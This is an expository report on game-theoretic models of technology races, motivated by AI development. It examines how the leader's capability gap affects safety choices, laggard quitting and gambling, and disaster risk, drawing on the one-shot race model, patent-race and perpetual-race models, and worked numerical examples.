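# When a larger lead does not make a technology race safer: capability gaps and risk in dynamic race models

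## What a capability gap does in the simplest race model

In a technology race, two or more companies or states compete to be first to build something that gives the winner a large and lasting advantage. A version built in haste may fail in a way that harms the winner, the losers and bystanders. Researchers study these races with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Much of the recent work concerns artificial intelligence, where the feared accident is a powerful system escaping its makers' control.

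The question is how the chance of disaster depends on the capability gap, meaning how far the leader's technology or knowledge is ahead of its nearest rival's. A wide gap seems safer, because a developer far ahead can stop to test what it has built, while one with a close rival cannot. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes one obstacle to slowing AI development: a firm that holds back may expect its competitors to carry on at full speed. A long lead seems to make this less of a worry.

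In the simplest mathematical model of an AI race, a larger lead makes the race safer, as one might expect, but this often doesn't hold in models where the race unfolds over time. Understanding how the simple model produces its result helps show where the models differ.

### Players, safety and enmity

A race model usually has two players, a leader and a laggard. Each has a capability, a single number for how quickly it could build the technology if it took no precautions. This number reflects the player's talent, money and equipment. Each player also chooses a level of safety, which is the probability that its technology works if it wins the race. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.9, there is a 90% chance that its technology works and a 10% chance of a shared disaster, an accident that harms every player.

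Precautions reduce speed or power, so a player must choose between a version of the technology that is more likely to win and one that is less likely to cause a disaster. This is called the safety-performance tradeoff. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* compares it to an investor's choice between risk and return. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives a Cold War example. President Eisenhower authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons without further approval if the Soviet Union invaded. This improved the odds of stopping an invasion if communications with Washington broke down, but Eisenhower knew that it also made an unintended nuclear war more likely.

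In these models, players may accept a higher chance of a disaster that hurts them too because they also want to prevent a rival from winning. Enmity measures how bad a rival's win is for a player. An enmity of 0 means the player does not mind who wins, and an enmity of 1 means a rival's win is as bad as a shared disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the example of an enmity of 0.4, which means a player regards a rival's win as 40% as bad as the disaster.

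Finally, we predict what the players will do by looking for an equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, explain it with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Going together to either shop is an equilibrium, even though one friend is always a little disappointed. An equilibrium isn't necessarily good for the players, and in a race it can be terrible for all of them.

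### One decision each, and the highest score wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman; technical report 2013, published in *AI & Society* in 2016) gives a minimal model of a technology race. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, once. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the technology first. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s*, the winner's chosen safety level. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* is enmity. Failure is a disaster, worth 0 to every team. The expected payoff is therefore *s* for the winner and (1 − *e*)*s* for each loser.

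Subtracting safety from capability puts the two on the same scale, so a team that is 0.1 behind can close the gap by giving up 0.1 of safety.

Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three cases, in which teams know nothing about capabilities, know only their own, or know everyone's. The baseline result comes from the third case. Hidden capabilities raise separate problems, which this report covers later. The paper states the baseline result briefly, but the payoffs are enough to derive it.

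Let the leader be ahead by a gap of Δ, and suppose it plans safety *s*. The laggard can accept defeat, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. Or it can undercut. To overtake, it has to bring its own safety just below *s* − Δ, and winning on those terms is worth almost exactly *s* − Δ. Undercutting therefore pays whenever

*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which rearranges to *s* > Δ/*e*.

If the leader plans more safety than Δ/*e*, the laggard will undercut it by taking fewer precautions. The leader then has to cut its own precautions to get back in front, the laggard cuts again, and safety keeps falling. Armstrong and colleagues describe this as a ratchet, which stops when the leader's safety reaches Δ/*e*. At that point the laggard could win only by cutting its safety to (1 − *e*) times the leader's, and winning at that level is worth no more to it than letting the leader win.

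The leader has no reason to move either. It is already winning, so less safety would only lower its own payoff, and more safety would hand the race to the laggard. If the gap is larger than enmity, Δ/*e* comes out above 1, and since safety cannot exceed 1 the leader simply takes every precaution. Hence:

winner's safety = Δ/*e* if the gap is smaller than enmity, and 1 otherwise.

This agrees with the formula in the original report and with the restatement by Bova and colleagues, who write the payoffs out in full.

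If enmity is 0.5 and the gap is 0.1, the winner's safety is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so the race ends in disaster 80% of the time. If the leader chose 0.3 instead, the laggard could win with safety just under 0.2. Winning would then be worth nearly 0.2 to the laggard and losing only half of 0.3, or 0.15, so it would undercut the leader. When the leader chooses 0.2, the laggard gains nothing by undercutting, because winning would require safety just under 0.1 and losing is already worth 0.1.

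If the gap widens to 0.4, the winner's safety rises to 0.8. To win, the laggard would have to cut its safety to 0.4, which would again give it the same payoff as losing. The chance of disaster falls to 20%.

| Gap (enmity 0.5) | Winner's safety | Safety at which the laggard stops undercutting | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% |
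| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% |

The baseline result is that a larger capability gap makes the winner safer, until it is perfectly safe. A given gap adds less safety when enmity is higher. With a gap of 0.1, the chance of disaster is 90% at enmity 1, 80% at enmity 0.5 and 50% at enmity 0.2.

The top row of the table deserves some suspicion. When the teams are exactly level, the formula gives zero safety for any enmity above zero, so even two developers who barely mind losing to each other would race to certain disaster. This happens because the model gives the whole prize to the team with the higher score, however small the difference, so a level team can always win by giving up slightly more safety than its rival.

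The payoffs also allow other equilibria, in which the leader's safety lies anywhere between Δ and Δ/*e*. These require the laggard to plan a level of safety so low that it would regret winning with it, and a ratchet that starts from full safety stops before reaching that level. Both ends of the range rise with the gap, so the baseline result does not depend on which equilibrium is chosen.

### Whose risk, and over what period

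The baseline result describes the winner's safety, but it is easy to read it as a claim about how recklessly each player behaves or how likely the race is to end badly. That reading is harmless in the one-shot model but misleading in dynamic models.

The laggard in the one-shot model is always the more reckless player. At enmity *e*, it plans (1 − *e*) times the leader's safety, which is half as much at 0.5 and none at 1. Yet it never causes a disaster itself, because it always loses and Armstrong and colleagues stipulate that only the winning team's safety matters. The laggard raises the risk indirectly, by pushing the leader to take fewer precautions. If laggards could sometimes win, or could deploy something dangerous while still behind, their own recklessness would also add to the risk.

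Overall disaster risk is the probability that the race ends in a shared disaster. If there is one winner and only one attempt, it is 1 minus the winner's safety. When players can make several attempts, overall risk can exceed the risk of a single attempt, and Stafford and colleagues distinguish between the two. Suppose each attempt by a cautious leader has a 5% chance of disaster, a 25% chance of winning and a 70% chance of achieving nothing. If the leader keeps trying until it wins or causes a disaster, the overall disaster risk is 5/30, or about 17%, more than three times the risk of a single attempt.

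Armstrong and colleagues also report the disaster risk averaged over all possible gaps. If two teams' capabilities are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and enmity is 0.5, their formula gives an average risk of about 42%. If capabilities range from 0 to 2 instead, the average drops to about 23%, because close races become rarer. These averages describe a race before anyone knows who is ahead, so a leader that knows the size of its gap cannot use them to work out how much danger it is in.

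### Two ways for the result to fail

In one of the two departures from the baseline that matter here, risk first rises and then falls as the capability gap grows. A relationship that changes direction in this way is called non-monotonic. Stafford and colleagues compare it to the end of a footrace. Runners who are neck and neck have a fair chance of winning without cheating. A runner who is behind but still in contention can win only by cutting the corner, and those who are hopelessly behind give up.

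The pattern can appear even without a long race. The model of Roussel and colleagues is also one-shot, but luck partly decides who wins, so a bigger gap improves the leader's odds without guaranteeing a win. Two states each choose between racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, and pausing, which is perfectly safe but slower. If the prize is winner-takes-all, a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good, and uncertainty is fairly low (0.1 in their notation), their formulas imply the following.

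With no gap, both states pausing is an equilibrium, and it carries no risk. At a gap of 0.1, the laggard races whatever the leader does, the leader does best to race too, and the risk is 15%. At 0.2, the leader is far enough ahead to pause whatever the laggard does. The laggard still races and wins about 38% of the time, which makes the overall risk about 6%. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". At 0.5, the laggard still races but wins so rarely that the risk is below half a percent.

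As the gap widens, the risk rises from 0 to 15%, then falls to 6% and then almost to zero. The initial rise depends on the two states pausing together when they are level, because both racing is also an equilibrium there, with the same 15% risk. The pattern differs sharply from the baseline because the laggard can now win by luck and safety has become an all-or-nothing choice. The states' preferences are not unusual, since defeat here is one third as bad as a disaster on the enmity scale, well inside the range that Armstrong and colleagues consider.

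In the one-shot model, a leader loses nothing by using its lead to take precautions, because it still wins and the game then ends. If the race continues, the lead itself has value. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms earn more the further ahead they are, and a leader that pauses lets its rival narrow the gap. The leader therefore has something to lose by being careful, and may have more to lose the larger its lead. In some models, leaders become less cautious as they pull ahead.

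### What a single decision leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues note in a footnote that the race could be modelled as a dynamic process "rather than rushing straight to the Nash equilibrium", but that the simple version is enough for useful insights. Researchers still build one-shot models. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), for example, firms divide a fixed stock of resources between speed and safety.

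The most obvious omission from such models is progress. Capabilities are fixed before anyone chooses, so the players cannot widen or close the gap. The laggard also cannot overtake through a breakthrough, so a leader with visible capabilities faces no threat except undercutting.

The one-shot model also leaves out waiting, so a team can be safer only by accepting a lower score. In a real race, a developer that trusts its rival not to move in the meantime may also wait a year, learn more, and then build something both safer and more powerful. Roussel and colleagues, listing the limits of their own model, expect that in a dynamic version pausing would stay rational until the gain from further safety fell below the gain from preemption (acting early to stop a rival from acting first).

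The simplest model also assumes that the laggard cannot cause a disaster. Roussel and colleagues point out that a player who has lost the race might still carry on and build its own system. In the first dynamic model discussed below, Stafford and colleagues let a laggard deploy a risky technology while it is still behind. This gives the leader a new reason to hurry, because winning quickly can prevent the laggard's accident.

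The state of a race is the set of facts that still affect what the players can do and gain from now on. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it consists of the two firms' capabilities and a safety threshold, which is the level of capability that society can currently handle. The state therefore determines the capability gap. A strategy specifies what a player will do in every state that might arise, including states that never do. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, the only parts of a strategy that matter are what to do when ahead, when behind and when tied.

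A Markov perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that depend only on the current state of the race, where no player can gain by changing their own strategy in any state. "Markov" means that two races that reach the same state by different routes continue in the same way. *Markov Perfect Equilibrium I. Observable Actions* (Maskin and Tirole, 2001) sums up this idea as "bygones are bygones". "Perfect" means that each player's strategy is a best response from every state onwards, which rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out when the time came.

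Among their reasons for using Markov perfect equilibrium, Maskin and Tirole say that it often reduces a large number of possible equilibria to a few, and that it isolates the effect of the state on behaviour. The second reason matters most for studying capability gaps. If players respond only to the state, any difference in their caution between a small gap and a large one must come from the gap or something else in the state, not from a past grievance or promise.

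Restricting firms to Markov strategies excludes agreements that depend on past good behaviour. A firm cannot say "I will hold back for as long as you have always held back", because whether the rival held back last year is not part of the state. These may be the very agreements that rivals would use to keep a race safe. For this reason, Fudenberg and Koh solve their model first with Markov strategies and then with strategies that can depend on everything that has happened so far.

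## How breakthroughs and overtaking keep a laggard in the race

Economists studied races with changing positions long before anyone applied such models to AI. Their standard case is the patent race. Two firms spend money on research, the first to make a discovery gets the patent, and the other gets nothing. Unlike in the one-shot model, the firms can see how the race is going and adjust their spending.

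These models are about how much effort firms put into a race. They include no shared disaster, so a firm that hurries may waste money but endangers nobody. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from the same competitive pressure and add a danger common to all firms, so they ask how far firms push a technology before stopping. The older models matter for safety because they show when a laggard gives up and stops pressuring the leader to hurry.

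### Why the smallest lead can end a race

In the earliest patent race models, a firm's past research doesn't affect its chance of making the discovery today. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) points out that such a contest isn't really a race, because no firm can ever be ahead.

In their own first model, a firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment rises with its experience, meaning the total time it has spent on research. Both firms work at the same fixed pace, and each knows exactly how much experience the other has. Research loses money at first and pays only once a firm has enough experience. The prize is large enough for one firm alone to expect a profit, but if both stayed to the end, both would expect a loss. One firm starts slightly earlier than the other.

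The laggard then quits at once, however short the head start. The reasoning works backwards from a later point in the race:

1. Each firm has a break-even point, the level of experience at which it could expect to cover its remaining costs even if its rival never left.
2. Both firms gain experience at the same pace, so the leader reaches its break-even point first.
3. From then on the leader will never leave. The laggard would still lose money against a permanent rival, so it has to drop out.
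4. Both firms can foresee this. The laggard cannot wear the leader down by holding on a little longer, so anything it spends in the meantime is wasted, and it leaves at the start.

Fudenberg and colleagues call this "ε-preemption", where ε stands for an arbitrarily small lead. It must be certain which firm has more experience, but the discovery itself can be unpredictable. A laggard that stayed in could still win by luck, and its chance might be almost as good as the leader's, but it quits because it can never become the favourite.

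The result also depends on the prize being too small for both firms to expect a profit if they stay to the end. Otherwise, a small lead would not deter the laggard.

### How a laggard gets in front

Leapfrogging means a laggard overtakes the leader, usually through a breakthrough. Fudenberg and colleagues show two ways the possibility of leapfrogging can keep a laggard working.

In a race model, dividing the research into stages can keep a laggard competing. Suppose a firm must first work out a concept and then turn it into a product, and everyone learns when a firm completes the first stage. The firm with less experience may get lucky and complete that stage first. Its chance of winning then jumps above its rival's, and the former leader may quit. Depending on the costs and the odds, the laggard may still give up at the start, but it may also compete until a certain date or for much longer.

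The value of the laggard's breakthrough can depend on when it comes. An early breakthrough drives the leader out of the race and leaves the laggard alone in the second stage. After a certain date, the leader has so much first-stage experience that it will stay in the race anyway, so a breakthrough is worth less to the laggard.

A laggard can also stay in the race without luck. In this version of the model, a firm must complete a fixed number of steps. In each period it can take zero, one or two steps, and taking two costs more than twice as much as taking one. Firms see each other's progress only at the end of each period, so a laggard can catch up before the leader can respond.

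Suppose the prize is worth 100, a single step costs 5 and a double step costs 12. The leader is one step from the finish and the laggard is two. The leader would prefer to pay 5 for a single step. If the laggard expected that, it would pay 12 for a double step and tie with the leader, which would give it an even chance of the prize, a chance worth 50. If the laggard expected the leader to pay for a double step, it would quit, and the leader would then have no reason to pay for one. In equilibrium, therefore, neither firm's choice can be predictable.

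In equilibrium, the leader takes the double step 76% of the time, and the laggard quits 86% of the time. The laggard then gains nothing on average by trying, because a 24% chance of winning 50 is worth exactly the 12 it would spend. The leader's expected payoff is 88 at either speed.

A laggard two steps behind can at best finish the period one step behind, a position with an expected value of zero. It therefore always quits, and the leader proceeds at the cheapest pace, whereas a leader only one step ahead usually sprints.

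A bigger prize changes nothing once the gap is two steps or more. At a gap of one step, it can make both firms work harder and leapfrogging more likely. If firms see each other's progress twice as often, the largest gap at which the laggard can still compete is halved. As the delay in seeing progress approaches zero, the smallest lead is again enough to make the laggard quit.

### Who works hardest, and at what distance

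*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) also studies a race with a finish line and no randomness, but its two players take turns and see every move. On each turn, a player chooses how much to spend, which determines how far they advance.

A player that can profitably reach the finish in one turn will do so. If its rival is too far away to do the same, the rival stops spending, because the leader would win on the next turn and any advance would be wasted. The leader is then safe and can finish at its own pace. Further from the finish, the same reasoning applies to reaching one of these safe positions. The winner therefore often behaves as if it had no rival. The exceptions are starting positions from which whoever moves first can reach a safe position in one turn. Under fairly mild conditions, these almost disappear as turns become very short.

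Besides being closer to the finish, a player can have an advantage because it values the prize more, is more patient or makes faster progress for the same money. In the doctoral thesis *Patent Races and Market Structure*, which includes this joint work, Vickers (1985) derives a formula for the case of very short turns. Suppose both players are equally patient and going twice as fast costs four times as much. A player that values the prize four times as highly as its rival can then win from almost twice as far away.

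Vickers also considers a player that doesn't want the prize and cares only about keeping its rival from getting it. In the terms used for AI races, this player acts on enmity alone. It has an advantage because it can stop spending once it reaches a position from which its rival will give up, whereas a player that wants to win must keep enough of the prize's value in reserve to cover the rest of the race.

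Luck makes the pattern of effort smoother. In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader works harder than the laggard, and both work harder as the gap narrows. Vickers's thesis includes a small numerical version in which the first player to complete three stages wins. Each player knows how many stages the other has left, and a player who works harder is likely to complete the next stage sooner. The table gives efforts for a prize worth 1, which determine the chances of winning.

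| Stages left: leader, laggard | Leader's effort | Laggard's effort | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 (level) | 0.667 | 0.667 | 50% |
| 1, 2 | 0.378 | 0.250 | 80% |
| 1, 3 | 0.170 | 0.069 | 94% |
| 2, 2 (level) | 0.359 | 0.359 | 50% |
| 2, 3 | 0.308 | 0.190 | 77% |
| 3, 3 (level) | 0.299 | 0.299 | 50% |

Effort is highest when the players are level and one stage from the end. Having a rival close behind can raise a leader's effort more than being near the end does. A leader with two stages left and a rival just behind works almost twice as hard as one with one stage left and a rival two stages behind.

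The leader works harder than the laggard, even though the laggard has more ground to make up. Rasmusen (1989) offers an explanation in *A Theory of Rivalry*, an unpublished paper on a similar contest. Both players work hardest when they are level. A laggard that catches up therefore improves its position but faces a more intense contest, while a leader that stays ahead keeps its position and avoids that contest, so the leader has more to gain from effort. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, also find that the leader works harder in a two-stage race, as do players on average in a laboratory experiment, *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*.

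The laggard in Vickers's random races never quits. In a version where the winner must get a set number of stages ahead, a laggard one stage behind works half as hard as it would if the race were level. Two stages behind, it works an eighth as hard, and three stages behind, a sixty-fourth as hard. It can reduce its effort gradually because the first small amount of effort costs almost nothing. A firm that had to pay for a laboratory before doing any research would have to choose between staying in the race and dropping out.

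In practice, laggards do not always give way to the leader. Doraszelski (2003) gives the example of Celera Genomics, which started behind in the race to sequence the human genome. It completed a draft in 2000 and, in his account, beat the Human Genome Project. He argues that existing models could not explain this, because the laggard gives way in multistage races and accumulated knowledge makes no difference in memoryless ones.

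### Leads without a finish line

*A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead* (Hörner, 2004) models a race with no finish line, so the leader's advantage cannot be defined as having less left to do. Two firms repeatedly try to innovate, and chance partly determines which succeeds. Both can respond to the state of the race, which is the difference between the numbers of innovations they have made. A firm can lose its lead and regain it later, but a lead can also become large enough to last.

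In the perpetual race, a firm invests when it is sufficiently far ahead, because a further success could leave its rival unable to catch up. It also invests when it is behind, both to regain the lead and to stop its rival from gaining a permanent one. Effort is therefore not generally highest when the firms are closest. A comfortable lead can be a reason to speed up because the leader still gains by extending it, whereas in the 1985 model of Harris and Vickers such a lead let the leader slow down.

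Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010), in *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, find that small changes in their model's parameters determine whether theory predicts continued competition or one entrenched leader. However, the people in their experiment changed their strategies much less sharply.

### The gap at which a laggard gives up

A small example shows how much the size of breakthroughs matters. The leader needs one more breakthrough to win and the laggard needs two. Both firms work steadily, and each has a 10% chance of a breakthrough every month. If both reach the finish in the same month, a coin toss decides the winner. *Chasing Contests* (Chen and Liu, 2024) studies a contest with the same starting positions, but its leader tends to put off work.

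To win, the laggard must first draw level. In 81% of months neither firm has a breakthrough and nothing changes. In 9% only the laggard has one and draws level, and in the remaining 10% the leader has one and wins. The laggard therefore has a 9/19, or about 47%, chance of drawing level before the leader wins. Both firms are then equally likely to win, so the laggard's overall chance is about 24%. In Vickers's race, a laggard in this position has a 20% chance, because it also works less hard than the leader.

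Suppose some breakthroughs are large enough to cover both steps at once. If one in five is that large, the laggard's chance rises to 29%. If half are, it rises to 37%. If all are, it rises to 50%, so being one step behind is no longer a disadvantage.

Large breakthroughs matter even more when the gap is wider. In the next table, a large breakthrough takes the laggard to the finish from any distance. The leader still needs one breakthrough, the prize is worth 100, and each month in the race costs 1.5. The expected gain is what the laggard would make on average by staying to the end.

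| Breakthroughs the laggard needs | Chance of winning, small steps only | Expected gain | Chance of winning, one in five large | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | +12 | 29% | +18 |
| 3 | 11% | −2 | 21% | +9 |
| 4 | 5% | −9 | 18% | +5 |
| 5 | 3% | −12 | 17% | +4 |

If every breakthrough is small, the laggard stays in the race when it needs two breakthroughs and quits when it needs three. If one breakthrough in five is large, it never quits, because its chance of winning stays above 16% however far behind it falls, and its expected winnings therefore cover its costs.

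The size of the gap at which a laggard gives up therefore depends on the chance of a large breakthrough, and its behaviour can change sharply near that point. For example, a laggard that needs three breakthroughs expects a small loss and quits if 3% of breakthroughs are large, but expects a small profit and works at full pace if 4% are. An observer who knew the size of the gap but not the chance of a large breakthrough could not tell whether the leader still had a serious rival.

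In *Hail Mary Pass*, Liu (2023) reaches a similar result when progress is continuous. A firm pays a fixed cost for as long as it stays in the race, and only the firm in front can make the final discovery. A laggard can choose between a steady route and one with uncertain progress. If the two are equally fast on average, Liu's equations imply that the gap at which the laggard quits is proportional to the uncertainty.

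For example, suppose the leader makes the final discovery at a rate of 20% a year, the prize is worth 25 years of research costs, and firms discount the future at 5% a year. The gap is in years of steady progress, and the uncertainty is the standard deviation of one year's progress, roughly how far a typical year differs from the average. If the standard deviation is one year, the laggard stays until it is about 2.3 years behind. At half a year it quits when about 1.2 years behind, and at a tenth of a year it quits when less than three months behind. With no uncertainty it quits as soon as it falls behind, as in the first model of Fudenberg and colleagues.

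The quitting point depends on the prize, the cost and the rate of final discovery, as well as on luck. In Liu's model, with a larger prize or a lower cost, the laggard stays in the race when further behind. A higher rate of final discovery makes the race more profitable but gives the laggard less time to catch up. A somewhat higher rate therefore keeps the laggard in for longer when discovery is slow, but makes it quit sooner when discovery is already fast.

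Making large breakthroughs easier can encourage or discourage a laggard, depending on how far behind it is. Andrews's *Two Ways to the Top* models a race in which a firm can advance in small steps or try for one unlikely success that would put it in front whatever the gap. When such attempts become cheaper, a laggard far behind works harder. A laggard close behind works less hard, because it now loses less by falling further back and gains less by moving far ahead.

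## Why a laggard gambles only when the gap is neither small nor large

In most of the races above, chance affects progress, but firms can't choose how much. Real developers often can, by either refining a method that already works or betting on an untried one that could bring a breakthrough or nothing at all. Economists call this a choice of variance, a measure of how widely results spread around their average.

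A laggard's choice to gamble on an untried method matters for safety if that method is more dangerous. The economic models of this choice don't include a disaster that would harm all the competitors, and in the main ones a laggard gambles at every gap at which it still competes. If gambling also raises the risk of such a disaster, a laggard may gamble only at middle-sized gaps.

### Why the player in front avoids risk

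Anderson and Cabral (2007), in *Go for broke or play it safe?*, study two players who choose at every moment how much risk to take. Their choices affect how much the lead fluctuates but not how it changes on average. Both players earn income throughout the race, and each earns more the further ahead it is, up to a limit given in an earlier version of the paper (Cabral and Anderson 2004). In equilibrium, patient players play it safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind.

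Suppose, for example, that the firm in front earns 1 a year, the firm behind earns nothing, and level firms earn 0.5 each. Each year the gap has a one-in-eight chance of moving one step in a firm's favour and the same chance of moving one step against it. Firms discount next year's income by about 6%. The last column gives the value of each position as an average yearly income.

| Position | Income now | Value of the position |
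|---|---|---|
| Two steps behind | 0 | 0.125 |
| One step behind | 0 | 0.25 |
| Level | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One step ahead | 1 | 0.75 |
| Two steps ahead | 1 | 0.875 |

A firm one step ahead would gain 0.125 by moving another step ahead and lose 0.25 by falling back to level, so it should refuse an even bet on moving one step either way. A firm one step behind should accept the same bet, because it would gain 0.25 by drawing level and lose only 0.125 by falling another step behind. The value curve is convex for a firm that is behind, steepening as it catches up, and concave for a firm that is ahead, flattening as its lead grows. Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, describes the leader's position as "things can only get worse" and the laggard's as "things can only get better". Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, gives conditions under which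 the leader chooses a safe technology and the laggard a risky one, and connects them to the idea in sport that a losing side has nothing to lose.

When the lead fluctuates continuously, with no average drift, there is an exact rule. Let *v* be the value of a position as an average income, *p* the income it brings now, *r* the discount rate and *s*² the variance of the lead over a year. Then

*v* − *p* = (*s*²/2*r*) × *v*″,

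where *v*″ is the curvature of the value, positive when the curve is convex. A player therefore wants more variance exactly when its position is worth more than its current income.

Patience matters for the same reason. Very impatient players value a position almost entirely by its current income, so a leader might gamble if a slightly larger lead would raise its income sharply. Patient players give more weight to the distant future, when today's leader may well be behind, so they value a lead at less than the income it currently brings.

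Level firms in the table are indifferent to an even bet. Anderson and Cabral also give a condition under which both players take risks when neither is far ahead. Comparing value with current income gives one such condition, which is that level firms must together earn less than they would if one pulled ahead. Suppose fierce competition cuts the income of level firms to 0.3 each. Being level is then worth 0.43, being one step ahead 0.72, and being one step behind 0.22. An even bet between being one step ahead and one step behind is worth 0.47, so both firms prefer to gamble. If the firms' combined income were the same at every gap, they could not both gain from more variance, because one firm's gain would be the other's loss.

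According to Seel and Strack's *Gambling in Contests* (2012), both players in Anderson and Cabral's model take risks until one player's lead passes a threshold, and then the leader switches to playing safe. The gap changes quickly while both gamble, so one player soon becomes dominant. The laggard has no reason to stop gambling even when it is very far behind, because gambling doesn't slow its average progress.

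### Taking a worse path because it is different

A laggard may also accept slower average progress to take a different path from the leader. In Cabral's 2000 model, two players each choose between two research paths in each period. They succeed or fail together if they choose the same path, and their results are independent if they don't. In Cabral's example, two laboratories looking for a better superconductor each choose a ceramic to test, and whether a ceramic works doesn't depend on which laboratory tests it.

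A laggard that follows the leader's path can never catch up, because the two firms succeed or fail together. If the leader's path has a 50% chance of success and the other path has a 45% chance, a laggard that takes the other path has a 22.5% chance of gaining a step and a 27.5% chance of losing one. On average it falls further behind, but with the values in the table above, a firm one step behind still benefits, because a step forward adds twice as much value as a step back removes. It would take the other path even if that path had only a 35% chance of success.

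The leader wants to take the same path as the laggard, while the laggard wants to take a different one. If the paths are equally promising, each therefore picks at random so that the other can't predict its choice. If one path is slightly better, Cabral finds that a leader far enough ahead takes it more than half the time and the laggard less than half, so the gap grows on average even though both spend the same amount. If one path is much better, both take it.

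### A gamble as the only reason to stay

The laggards in these models can't quit, but in Liu's *Hail Mary Pass* they can, and the risky route can also be slower on average than the steady one. The title refers to a long, desperate throw in American football, usually made by a team about to lose.

A laggard in Liu's contest takes the risky route for as long as it stays in the race, however poor that route is on average. If it and the leader both took the steady route, the gap would never change. The laggard would then pay research costs and be certain to lose, so it would do better to quit.

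In the earlier example with a standard deviation of one year, the two routes were equally fast on average and the laggard quit when about 2.3 years behind. Liu's equations imply that if the risky route is only half as fast, the laggard still takes it, but quits when about 1.8 years behind. Even if the risky route makes no progress on average, the laggard takes it until about 1.4 years behind. As the risky route's variance shrinks to zero, the gap at which the laggard quits also falls to zero, as before.

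The leader takes the steady route if the risky one is no faster on average. If the risky route is faster by less than 23% in this example, the leader takes it only when the laggard is close to quitting, because a success would then drive the laggard out and a failure would still leave the leader with a large lead. If the risky route is 10% faster, the leader starts gambling when the gap is within about 0.85 years of the laggard's quitting point. Above 23%, both players always take the risky route.

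Research costs therefore put an upper limit on the gaps at which a laggard gambles. Liu's model has no lower limit, because the laggard gambles as soon as it is behind. One can appear if gambling itself has a cost.

### Adding the cost of a disaster

The following example does not come from any of these papers. A laggard is behind by a gap *G* with one round left. Its progress relative to the leader in that round is drawn from a normal distribution (the bell curve) centred on zero, and the laggard wins if the draw is larger than *G*. The standard deviation is 1 if the laggard plays safe and 2 if it gambles.

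Gambling also raises the risk of a shared disaster. Suppose the laggard dislikes this added risk as much as a 10-percentage-point drop in its chance of winning.

| Gap | Chance of winning, safe | Chance of winning, risky | Gain from gambling (points) | Gain after disaster cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 | −10 |
| 1 | 16% | 31% | 15 | +5 |
| 1.5 | 7% | 23% | 16 | +6 |
| 2 | 2% | 16% | 14 | +4 |
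| 3 | 0.1% | 7% | 7 | −3 |
| 4 | under 0.01% | 2% | 2 | −8 |

The laggard gambles only when the gap is between about 0.55 and 2.5. When the players are level, a wider spread is as likely to hurt as to help, so gambling doesn't improve the chance of winning. When the gap is very large, even a risky draw rarely closes it. Gambling helps most at a gap of about 1.4, which a safe draw seldom closes but a risky one often does.

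*Optimal Asset Allocation and Risk Shifting in Money Management* describes a similar pattern among fund managers, who attract more money if they outperform others. A manager gambles to finish ahead of a benchmark only when the fund's performance relative to that benchmark is within a finite range. Depending on the manager's tolerance for risk, the gamble can make the fund more or less volatile.

Making the gamble less dangerous can increase the overall risk of disaster. Gambling never adds more than about 16 percentage points to the laggard's chance of winning, so the laggard would never gamble if it counted the expected harm from disaster as equal to losing 17 points. If better precautions reduced that harm to 10 points, it would start gambling at middle-sized gaps, creating a risk where there had been none. Similarly, in Seel and Strack's model of a contest where players can go bankrupt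 and can't see each other's results, expected losses are highest when the gamble is only slightly unfavourable, because players then keep gambling for longer.

### When a player expecting to lose has less to fear

The upper limit of 2.5 holds only if the laggard would still lose 10 points in a disaster when its defeat is almost certain. That depends on how much the laggard still has to lose at that point.

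Take the payoffs of the one-shot model, in which a player's own win is worth 1, a rival's win is worth 1 − *e* and a disaster is worth 0, where *e* is enmity. Suppose gambling carries a 10% chance of an accident that ends the race in disaster, whoever would have won, and playing safe carries none. If the laggard's chance of winning without an accident is *p*ₛ when it plays safe and *p*ᵣ when it gambles, it gambles when

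*p*ᵣ − *p*ₛ > 0.1 × [(1 − *e*)/*e* + *p*ᵣ].

The right-hand side is the loss from the risk of disaster, measured in chances of winning. As defeat becomes certain, *p*ᵣ approaches zero and the loss falls to 0.1 × (1 − *e*)/*e*. Some loss remains because an accident would destroy what the laggard would still have after losing to its rival.

| Enmity | Gaps at which the laggard gambles |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | None |
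| 0.5 | 0.8 to 2.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 to 4.5 |
| 1 | All gaps above 0.2 |

At low enmity, the laggard would rather lose than risk an accident. At an enmity of 1, it considers losing no better than a disaster, so it gambles for even a tiny chance of winning when it is far behind. A laggard therefore limits its gambling to middle-sized gaps only if it strongly dislikes losing but would still much rather lose than cause a disaster.

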